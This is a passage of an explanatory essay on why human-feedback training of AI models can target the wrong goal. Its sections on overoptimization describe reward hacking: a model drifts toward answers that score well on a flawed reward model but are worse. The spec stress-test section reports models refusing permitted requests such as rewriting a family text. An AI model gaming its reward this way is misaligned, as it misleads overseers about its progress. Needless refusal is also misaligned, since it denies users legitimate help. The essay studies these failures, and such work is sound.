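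It also isn't obvious how much later to ask for a rating. Liang and colleagues also tried their method on a chatbot that recommends university courses. A student who takes a hard statistics course might regret it in week three, be glad of it at graduation and never use it again. The student could give a rating at each of these points with full knowledge of what had happened so far, and even a rater who could see the student's whole life would have to decide how much a miserable term matters. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that a simple simulation may not capture long, complicated chains of cause and effect.

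Apparent misspecification may come partly from raters not knowing the future. How much will vary by task, but developers could measure it by dividing similar raters into four groups. Two groups would answer the original question and two a reworded one, and one group in each pair would also see the likely consequences. If showing consequences with the original question changed the ratings as much as showing them with the reworded one, the problem was mostly missing information. If the ratings changed only when the wording did, the problem was the question.

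### Can developers write down what they want?

Developers could try to avoid asking raters bad questions by writing a detailed specification of how a model should behave and having people or AI evaluators judge answers against it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where such a specification fails.

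One study drew random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and used AI models to write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve leading models of the time answered the requests. In more than 220,000 of about 300,000 cases, at least two of the models differed significantly in which value they favoured.

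Zhang and colleagues then gave OpenAI's complete Model Spec to three AI evaluators (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and asked whether 5,000 answers by OpenAI's models complied with it. Any two evaluators gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time. Overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude found problems with 48% of the answers and the other two with about 36%, but in some cases Claude approved answers that the others faulted.

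In one dispute, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The o3 evaluator found nothing false in it and approved, but Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate. In another, a user asked the model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini accepted the refusal because the Spec lets a model politely push back, as a conscientious employee might. Claude judged that the model should have helped, since people may have their own texts rewritten.

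The evaluators had the same request, answer and rules. The researchers checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the principles and few from oversights. Some would still be easy to settle. The evaluators also disagreed about whether an educational example of how banks assess loans needs a disclaimer, and OpenAI could state when it wants one. If its staff already had a view, the evaluators were missing a fact about what the text meant. But if nobody at OpenAI had considered the case, that fact did not exist, and a fully informed evaluator could not have settled the question either.

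Rewording can't settle a conflict between two principles unless someone decides which comes first. Zhang and colleagues describe requests for information that could serve either research or harm. Providing it may break the safety rules, and refusing may break the instruction to assume that users mean well. All five OpenAI models they tested failed the compliance check on about 1% of requests overall, but on 5% of those where they disagreed most.

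A text can also be too loose. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. All five answers passed, although only some suggested safer ways to stay protected.

The researchers designed these requests to be difficult, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often the models fail in ordinary conversations. Their reading of the Spec is also open to dispute. They count the models' refusal to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good as a violation, partly because the subject has become politically controversial. But controversy doesn't change the medical evidence, and another reader could reasonably put accuracy first.

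### Judgment where the instructions run out

Employers have the same problem with people, because employment contracts don't cover everything that might happen. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws on long-standing research in law and economics on such incomplete contracts, and treats misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem that better engineering alone won't remove. A landlord's human assistant, for example, fills the gaps in a contract with common knowledge about how to treat people. No clause forbids deceiving tenants, but the assistant knows that many people would consider it wrong. The paper proposes building AI that can likewise recognize what a community considers wrongful and count that against doing it.

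In October 2026, OpenAI moved its Model Spec some way in this direction. It reorganised the text around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did this because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to what people intend and open to their oversight. The company also dropped most of its detailed style rules. It now treats users' comments and context as the evidence of how they like their answers, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

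The new text partly addresses all three kinds of misspecified goal. On approval versus benefit, OpenAI wants a model to consider how the user might respond to relevant facts, overlooked consequences or more time to think. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the example of an angry email that the sender might regret. The model can mention that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will later think as a decision the user has already made. In another example, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court ruling. The model should report what supporters and critics of the ruling say, even though, as Mowshowitz remarks, slanted coverage might be the way to get a thumbs-up if nothing else mattered.

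According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. But OpenAI also moved the principle about controlling an action's side effects from the level that only the company sets to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference. When criteria miss their purpose, a model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter.

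Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, while the five values often conflict in the cases where a model needs help. In the landlord's letter, for example, faithfulness to the user favours leaving out the tenant's rights, while care for the tenant favours including them. A rater who knew the whole Spec by heart would know to consider both values, but would still have to weigh them against each other.

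Evaluators may also agree less when they have more room for judgment. Two people can count sources and get the same number, but they may disagree about whether an answer shows care. Developers who choose values over rules accept some of that disagreement in exchange for fewer answers that follow a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the aims in the Spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

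### Could a well-informed rater reject the question?

A fully informed rater would know why the developers were collecting ratings. If this rater saw twelve useless links score higher than the one page that mattered, they could tell the developers that their rule was defeating its purpose. Perhaps misspecified goals are information gaps after all, but ones where the developers lack information about their own question.

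This seems right for the rule about sources. The developers would presumably want to know about the problem and fix the rule, but raters can't tell them through a form that has only one button for each answer. If some raters break the rule and choose the answer that serves the rule's purpose, the developers can't distinguish them from raters who miscounted the links.

The rating form needs a place for objections, and someone with the power to change the question has to read them. OpenAI's expert testers said that the GPT-4o update felt wrong, but the people in charge, who heard them, gave more weight to good test results than to a vague unease. OpenAI later promised to block launches over concerns it can't quantify, which gives such objections more weight. Raters who earn a fixed sum per comparison might also need some protection, since they lose money when they stop to argue with the instructions.

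Developers who accept an objection would need to collect the affected comparisons again, because a reward model trained on answers to both the old question and the new one would learn a mixture of the two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend this kind of regular revision, and informed raters can make it work better by noticing an omitted quality before it has fallen far.

A fully informed rater can still fail to object to the question, because information does not change the rater's values. A rater who thinks a landlord's chatbot should serve the landlord will see nothing wrong with a rating question that ignores the tenant, while another rater with the same facts may find it outrageous. The developers would learn from this disagreement that the question is contested, but not what to replace it with. If they recruited only landlords, they might not learn even that, so they also need to hear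 from people who are affected by the answers but will never rate one.

Developers could look for this problem without waiting for complaints. For a sample of comparisons, they could ask raters the original question and then ask which of the two answers a model should learn from. Suppose that in 40 out of 50 cases like the landlord's, raters say that the misleading letter does more of what the user wanted but that the model should learn from the honest one. The developers would then know which instruction to rewrite, even though the raters had answered the original question correctly every time.

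## If every rating were right, would the learned reward be right?

Suppose a single rater knows every relevant fact, never contradicts themselves, and answers exactly the question the developers should have asked, so every rating is right. The AI still learns from a reward model that developers fitted to a limited number of the rater's choices, rather than from the rater directly, and that reward model can be wrong.

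### The same choices from different rewards

An AI agent looks after a company's website, which is working but slow. The agent can leave it alone or try a repair that has a 50% chance of making the site fast and a 50% chance of taking it down. The rater has compared many finished jobs, and always prefers a fast site to a slow one and a slow site to none at all. Two quite different reward functions fit all of those choices:

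| | Speed matters most | Staying online matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Site down | 0 | 0 |
| Site slow | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Site fast | 2 | 2 |
| Trying the repair, on average | 1 | 1 |

The agent should try the repair if speed matters most, because 1 is more than 0.8, but leave the site alone if staying online matters most. More comparisons of finished jobs wouldn't show which reward is right, because both rewards predict the same choice in every comparison.

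A rater who sometimes made mistakes would have given the developers more information, because the rate of mistakes shows how much the rater cares. If the rater's choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who cared most about speed would choose the fast site over the slow one 77% of the time, and someone who cared most about staying online would do so only 55% of the time. If the rater never makes a mistake, moving the scores further apart always improves the formula's fit, so the size of the gaps between scores depends on when the developers stop fitting.

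This is an example of partial identifiability, which means that several reward functions fit the data equally well, even if the data are unlimited. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity different kinds of data leave. Write $f(R)$ for the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ for whatever the developers want to work out from it, such as the best way for an agent to behave. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

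$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

Feedback data is sufficient for a decision if all the rewards that fit it lead to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues found that most of the data sources they studied meet this condition if the agent will act in the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons don't meet it when actions have uncertain results, because they may show little more than how the outcomes rank. Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise can determine the reward almost completely, but only with unlimited data and noise of exactly that form.

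Developers could get the missing information by asking raters about gambles. If a rater prefers a slow site to an even chance of a fast site or no site, speed can't matter as much as the first reward implies. Skalse and colleagues show that, with enough such choices, any remaining ambiguity doesn't affect how an agent should act in that environment. A fully informed and consistent rater could answer these questions, but real people often contradict themselves when choosing between gambles.

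Ratings also don't show which prompts matter most, because raters normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Suppose one model writes better poems and another gives better advice about drug doses. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that two people can agree on the better answer to every prompt and still disagree about which model is better overall. No method that uses only those choices can pick the right model for both. Developers would have to ask raters how much better one answer is, or have them compare whole models.

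### Rules that fit the ratings and then fail

In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin that is always at the right end of the level. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites it as a case where agents can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin. Nothing in the training levels distinguishes the two goals, so the mistake shows only when someone moves the coin.

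Reward models can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the rater always chooses the more accurate of two medical answers, and in all 10,000 comparisons the more accurate answer is also the longer one. "Accurate answers are better" and "longer answers are better" then fit the ratings equally well, and length is much easier to measure. The second rule fails when the longer answer is less accurate. Real data would rarely be this neat, but a reward model can still give points for a feature just because it usually accompanies good answers.

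In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found three things that make such mistakes worse: irrelevant features that accompany good behaviour, noise in the ratings, and important information missing from what the learning system observes. A perfect rater would remove the noise, but the irrelevant features would remain. The reward model might also lack information that the rater had, for example if the rater checked a source that was not in the reward model's input.

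Casper and colleagues count misgeneralization from correctly labelled data among the fundamental problems of RLHF. A critique can't fix it, because the rater has already made the right choice. The reward model lacks the reason for that choice. The rater knows that length was irrelevant but can't say so by clicking on an answer. Written reasons would help, though Casper and colleagues note that they are difficult to turn into a reward.

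Developers can also look for comparisons that separate the two rules, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one. But they have to suspect length first, and they would have to suspect many other features too. One shortcut is to collect more ratings where the reward model's predictions are uncertain, but a model that relies on length may predict with high confidence that the long wrong answer is better.

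Even unlimited data may not be enough if the AI later works under different conditions. Skalse and colleagues prove this for several methods that learn a reward by watching someone act. For example, a person keeps pressing the button on a faulty drinks machine that gives coffee half the time and tea the other half. An observer can infer at most how much the person values a press on average. Coffee might be worth 10 and tea 0, or the reverse. Once an engineer repairs the machine so that it always gives coffee, a press could be worth either 10 or 0. Ratings have an advantage here because a rater can compare coffee with tea directly.

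### Training finds the errors

A reward model can be right about nearly everything the AI currently writes and still be a bad target for training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to a prompt. In a version of that example, the AI initially gives a good answer (true value 9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (6) 49% of the time and a bad one (4) 2% of the time. The reward model scores each answer at 60% of its true value, but adds 4 points for a feature that only the bad answer has. The scores are 5.4, 3.6 and 6.4, so the bad answer scores highest.

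The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, and only about 4% of random pairs of answers would include the bad one. But training magnifies differences in score, and it does so more strongly as developers weaken $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the starting model:

| Penalty $\beta$ | How often the AI gives the bad answer | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 4.5 | 7.4 |
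| 1 | 9% | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| 0.2 | 86% | 6.3 | 4.7 |

At first, training mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, so the true value rises. Then it replaces good answers with the bad one. The score rises throughout this process, called reward overoptimization, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

The classic experiment on this question is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human ratings are expensive and noisy, the researchers used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They treated its scores as the truth and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one, so the ratings were perfectly consistent and, by definition, right. They then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these choices and optimized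 a language model against the smaller models' scores.

They did this either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curves, the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model's, using $d$, the square root of a standard measure of difference called the KL divergence. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a $d$ of about 2.4. With constants $a$ and $b$ that differ between the two methods, the gain in gold score was approximately:

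$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ describes the benefit of optimizing, and $b$ describes how fast errors reduce it. For best-of-$n$, the gain is greatest at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at $d = a/b$. Halving $b$ would double both the largest possible gain and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

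The gold model's ratings were correct by definition, so the fall must have come from the smaller models' failure to copy it. Any difference between ratings and what people want, which the experiment leaves out, would add to the problem. The experiment also used a language model in place of a person, and the errors of a model copying a person could follow a different pattern.

Not every error causes a decline. If a reward model's score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high-scoring answers still raises the true value, but by less than it raises the score. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true value, an answer that scores 5 points above average will be about 4 points above average in true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, where the link between score and true value weakens.

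Researchers disagree about how inevitable the decline is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls overoptimization a structural guarantee that persists across training methods and model sizes. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that imperfection alone doesn't determine the shape of the curve, since a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount does no harm. The paper cites an analysis in which the true value could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour answers that training can reach.

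Most implementations as of 2026 use the penalty for drifting as a safeguard, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at a given distance. Developers without a gold score still have to guess where the peak is.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a related argument about much more capable agents. It gives conditions under which almost any objective that judges an agent by outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

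### Would more ratings help?

More ratings help, but the returns diminish quickly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how fast the benefit grows with the number of comparisons. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 choices made by a larger gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each reward model, they found the largest gain in gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling could achieve. That gain grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%, and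 doubling them again would add less than 3%. A plain logarithm fits some of the data almost as well, and it also implies slow growth.

They also derive a ceiling on the gain from an idealised model in which each answer's true value is an independent draw from a bell curve:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true values, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ is the KL divergence developers allow. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, letting the AI move further from its starting point adds no benefit and risks overoptimization.

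The ceiling is the same with or without Bradley-Terry noise in the ratings. $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers, and if the answers' values are all independent, even a perfect rater's choices give no information about the rest. Real reward models do better because they generalize from one answer to another, but this generalization also causes their errors. The experiments showed the same slow growth when noise changed a third of the labels.

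Rating the AI's new answers can help more than collecting extra ratings of old ones, because the new ratings cover what the AI has started to write. In the three-answer example, the bad answer makes up 23% of the output when $\beta$ is 0.5, so the rater would soon see and reject it. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the gain from reinforcement learning. The extra rounds reduce the losses described by $b$ but leave $a$ unchanged, so they wouldn't remove the disappointment caused by ordinary noise. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round.

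Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a gold model as the rater. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when training moved the AI far from its starting point. By the fourth round, this no longer happened if they restarted the AI from its original version each time. Keeping the ratings from all earlier rounds worked best. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained with every method they tried.

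When they instead continued training the AI from the previous round, it often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with new ratings. Casper and colleagues describe one way this can happen. If a reward model scores some kind of answer too high, the AI gives it more often, so raters can correct the error. But if the reward model scores a good kind of answer too low, the AI stops giving it, so raters no longer see it and can't correct the score. Developers would have to add answers that the AI no longer writes to the ones raters see.

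These experiments used small models. Wolf and colleagues trained an AI with only 410 million parameters, and larger reward models did better than smaller ones in both their experiments and Gao and colleagues'. Current reward models may therefore tolerate more optimization, but current AIs may also be better at finding any remaining errors.

### Telling values from mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the rater makes no mistakes. Developers with real ratings have to decide which choices express what the rater wants and which are mistakes, and they can't tell from the choices alone.

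Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why. They split a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes every bias and error. Someone who observes the person sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Suppose a rater always chooses honest letters over misleading ones. At least three explanations fit:

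- The rater values honesty and chooses what they value.
- The rater values deception and always chooses the opposite of what they value.
- The rater values nothing and chooses honest letters out of habit.

More observations can't rule any of these out, because all three predict every choice perfectly. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. If the AI has no other information about what the person wants, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour will be at least half the worst possible loss.

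Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so "values deception and always gets it wrong" is almost as simple as the sensible explanation. The habit explanation is probably simpler than the sensible one. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the habit explanation contains little else, while a sensible explanation also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. The researchers prove that the strange explanations are about as simple as possible in a reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that the sensible one is more complex.

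Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point in "The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard". He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do in every possible situation. Even then, he says, nobody knows a general way to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. An AI with a perfect model of the person's behaviour can imitate them, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, it also needs a model of those mistakes, which predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't provide. Christiano thinks simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

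The Bradley-Terry formula is one such simple model, since it allows only for random mistakes. If a rater consistently prefers confident answers because they sound expert, the reward learned with this formula will be higher for confident answers, as if the rater valued confidence itself.

Most of this problem would disappear if the rater made no mistakes. Developers could take each choice at face value, which would rule out the explanation that the rater values deception. Predicting the rater's judgments accurately would also be enough, because the AI wouldn't need to improve on them. The difficulties with risk, new answers and overoptimization would remain.

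A fully informed and consistent rater can still make mistakes. A rater could know that confidence is no sign of expertise, choose the confident answer every time anyway, and wish they didn't. The ratings would look the same if the rater just enjoyed confident writing. Developers could ask the rater which it is, and the reply would be useful evidence, but they would then have to decide whether to trust it over the ratings.

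Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people judge each other's wants and mistakes using shared assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which observation alone can't supply. This doesn't mean that nobody can know what anyone wants, since people make these judgments all the time and often agree. Some of the assumptions are hardly controversial, such as that raters don't systematically choose what they hate. Even experts dispute others, as when Savage and Allais disagreed about whether choosing inconsistently between gambles is an error. Developers could learn from more ratings how often people make such choices, but not whether to train an AI to respect or correct them.

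## Can the target be what people would want if fully informed?

Developers could give raters time to learn more and think for longer, then let them decide for themselves which of their earlier choices were mistakes. If people revise their values in the process, assistance can improve more than their grasp of the facts.

Suppose a rater favours gentle, vague answers when families of dying patients ask questions, because the rater values kindness more than candour. An assistant then shows the rater hospice nurses' accounts of families who were left unprepared by vague answers and wished someone had been plain. The rater now prefers plain answers. The earlier preference rested on a mistake about what was kind, though it had looked like a value that no fact could change. With enough help, the ratings might eventually stop changing, and developers could treat the final ones as right by definition.

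Some evidence supports this hope. Learning facts about foreign aid changed what Americans wanted their government to spend, and students revised many of their conflicting choices about retirement when they saw those choices side by side.

### Three ways to imagine a better judge

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) defines alignment along these lines. People answer questions about their values unreliably because they are biased, lack expert knowledge and can think only so much. The paper takes the right answer to be the one a person would give if someone pointed out their biases and they had all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think.

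Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit. A rater may believe that a chatbot should never lie, yet approve when it tells a four-year-old that her drawing is the best in the world. To reach equilibrium, the rater has to change the judgment or add an exception to the principle.

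Debate is one way to approximate what people would want if fully informed. In an example from Irving and Askell, two AIs argue about whether the judge should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. One objects that Bali is too hot, and the other replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. The judge can check this reply without knowing anything about Bali, because it is about their own preferences. But Irving and Askell warn that a judge who welcomes arguments for a prejudice could come out of a debate more prejudiced. They suspect that debate improves the judgment of people above some threshold of ability and worsens the judgment of people below it. They also say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people.

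Christiano (2018) gives a more exact definition in *Humans Consulting HCH*. A man called Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. This arrangement, called HCH for "Humans Consulting HCH", is amplification carried to its limit. Christiano considers it the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgment, but says it has plenty of problems.

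A reader of Christiano's post pointed out one of them, which is that several different answers may satisfy the definition. Suppose Hugh asks the machine the very question he has to answer, and let $f(a)$ be his answer after the machine says $a$. Since the machine has to match Hugh, a valid answer must satisfy

$$a = f(a)$$

Every answer satisfies this equation if Hugh trusts the machine and repeats whatever it says, but neither yes nor no does if he is contrary and always reverses its answer. Developers could start from Hugh's unaided answer and add one copy at a time. This gives the trusting Hugh a single answer, but the contrary Hugh would switch between yes and no forever. These extreme cases are unlikely, since a sensible Hugh would ask the machine smaller questions instead, but they show that "what Hugh would say after enough consultation" can be ambiguous or have no answer, even when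 we know exactly how Hugh behaves.

The most ambitious version comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A doesn't help him. Yudkowsky would have a superintelligent AI work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

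The third condition goes beyond correcting facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred is really acting out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his decision. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't what Fred wants in the relevant sense. Fred may already know everything about Steve, so the correction has to change his motives rather than his knowledge. The fully informed rater, whose values stay the same, would not get this correction.

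Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust such a prediction. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is how much the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't get it. He says the AI should need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it, and should stop safely if people's wishes are too chaotic to predict.

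Yudkowsky is much more cautious about people acting on what they think someone else would want if fully informed. A friend should go no further than Fred would readily agree to, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him. Developers who correct raters today are in the friend's position, since they can't predict anyone's moral growth either.

### The good as what one would want

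Philosophers had already developed a similar theory to explain what makes something good for a person. The simplest version, that whatever I want is good for me, has the problem that I can want a drug because I don't know what it will do to me in ten years. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed counting only the desires that would survive what he called "cognitive psychotherapy". Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that a person undergoing it repeatedly and vividly pictures every relevant fact, drawing on the science of the day and publicly available evidence. A smoker, for instance, would keep picturing diseased lungs, and if the desire to smoke survived, it would be rational in Brandt's sense.

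However, an informed version of me might want things that are no use to me. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of a labourer who never studied mathematics. His fully informed self has felt the joy of proving theorems and wants to spend the evening proving one, but the labourer would be miserable doing so.

Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this by making the informed self an adviser. The labourer's good is what the adviser would want the labourer to want, given the labourer's actual situation, so an adviser who loves theorems can still recommend an evening of football.

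The theory is appealing partly because it makes a person's good depend on something in that person. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes the alternative as alienating, because people would have little reason to care about a good unconnected to anything that moves them. The theory also seems to let AI developers avoid deciding what is good for everyone else.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists informed preferences as one of several possible targets for AI. To see how these targets differ, suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to write an email resigning from her job today.

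| Target | What the chatbot might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Write exactly what she asked for |
| Expressed intentions | Keep the email friendly, since she will obviously need a reference |
| Revealed preferences | Help her put it off, because she has written and deleted five such emails |
| Informed preferences | Suggest resigning next month, because she would want that if she knew a bonus was due |
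| Interests or well-being | Encourage her to stay if the job is good for her, even if she would still want to leave |
| Moral values | Suggest giving the ward time to replace her |

One of Gabriel's two objections to informed preferences is that developers can't observe them, so they must infer what people would choose if informed from what they actually choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. If a rater picks the longer answer after ten seconds and the shorter one after ten minutes, the second choice counts for more. They hope this will help separate wants from mistakes, which observation alone can't do. The assumption is reasonable, but a rater who spends ten minutes finding excuses for a first impression would violate it.

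Gabriel's other objection goes back to David Hume, who held that full information is compatible with any goal. A man who wants to humiliate his ex-wife may know exactly how she would feel, and want to do it for that reason. Some philosophers reply that a truly rational person wouldn't pursue cruel or worthless ends, such as devoting a lifetime to counting blades of grass. But they disagree about which ends reason rules out, so developers who relied on this reply would have to choose between their views. Developers would also have to decide whose informed preferences count. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises this question about everyone an assistant affects besides its user.

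### Can one adviser understand two lives?

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to enter a convent or keep touring as a jazz musician. A fully informed version of her would need to know what both lives are like to advise her. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that no one could meet this requirement.

The argument, which the writer Gwern sets out in *Against utilitarianism*, rules out each way the adviser could learn about the two lives. If she only hears descriptions of them, she may miss what she could learn only by living them. If she lives one after the other, the first affects the second, because a nun who remembers twenty years of late nights in clubs doesn't have the same experience as a nun who never knew them. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she never remembers both at once, and her judgments at different times may conflict.

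Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. Suppose someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Normally, only a sympathetic person can fully appreciate the first life and only an obtuse person the second. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own, and so no basis for preferring either. Rosati also doubted that people would care what such an adviser wanted. A person without empathy may have no more reason to follow an empathetic adviser than someone who hates chocolate has to order the dessert that an imaginary chocolate-lover would choose.

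Norlin accepts that imagining such an adviser leads to difficulties, but he isn't convinced that Rosati has shown one to be impossible. He also points out that her arguments don't affect less demanding theories, such as one based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. On whether people would care about the advice, Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that people's ideals about who they want to be are already part of what motivates them. Someone who lacks empathy but wishes they had more has a reason to listen.

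Gwern rejects Sobel's demand that the adviser never make a mistake, because no way of making moral decisions could meet it. One of Gwern's readers adds that a theory can be useful even if it leaves some lives unranked, just as "bald" is a useful word although some heads are borderline. We can be sure that a day with a good book is better than a day of being beaten up, even if we can't rank the convent and the jazz clubs.

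Even with these replies, full information doesn't completely define what is good for someone, but a rater seldom needs a complete definition. A rater can decide whether a summary should mention a condition on passenger numbers without having experienced two different lives. Even for the woman's question, the rater only has to judge an answer, and can prefer one that describes both lives honestly and leaves open which is better.

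### The same facts, shown differently

Brandt's procedure requires presenting facts vividly, but a fact can be presented vividly in many ways. Velleman objected that how we represent facts can affect what we want, so the facts alone don't determine which desires would survive the procedure.

Suppose a rater compares two answers about a vaccine that causes a serious reaction in one person in a million and prevents a disease that kills one unvaccinated person in a thousand. One assistant shows the rater a chart. Another shows a film about a child who had the reaction, then the chart. A third shows the chart, then a film about a child who died of the disease. All three presentations are accurate. The rater's view of how prominently an answer should mention the risk might depend on which assistant helped, and the rater could keep that view while remembering both numbers.

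Even if everyone is shown everything, someone still has to choose the order and the number of films. If vaccinated and unvaccinated people were equally common, a thousand films about the disease for every film about the reaction would roughly match the risks, but nobody would watch them all. One film of each would give the rare reaction far more attention than its share of the harm. Unlike the one-sided persuasion in the Hong Kong experiment, this problem arises even though the assistant leaves nothing out and has no view of its own to promote.

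How much this matters is partly an empirical question. The tram rater would probably object to the missing condition regardless of the order in which they learned the facts. Developers could present the same material to similar raters in several different ways, and treat a rating as informed only if it stays much the same.

### When learning changes the judge

Some facts can be learned only through an experience that also changes what a person cares about. L. A. Paul called such experiences transformative in a 2014 book. Examples in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* include becoming a parent, going to war and facing a serious illness.

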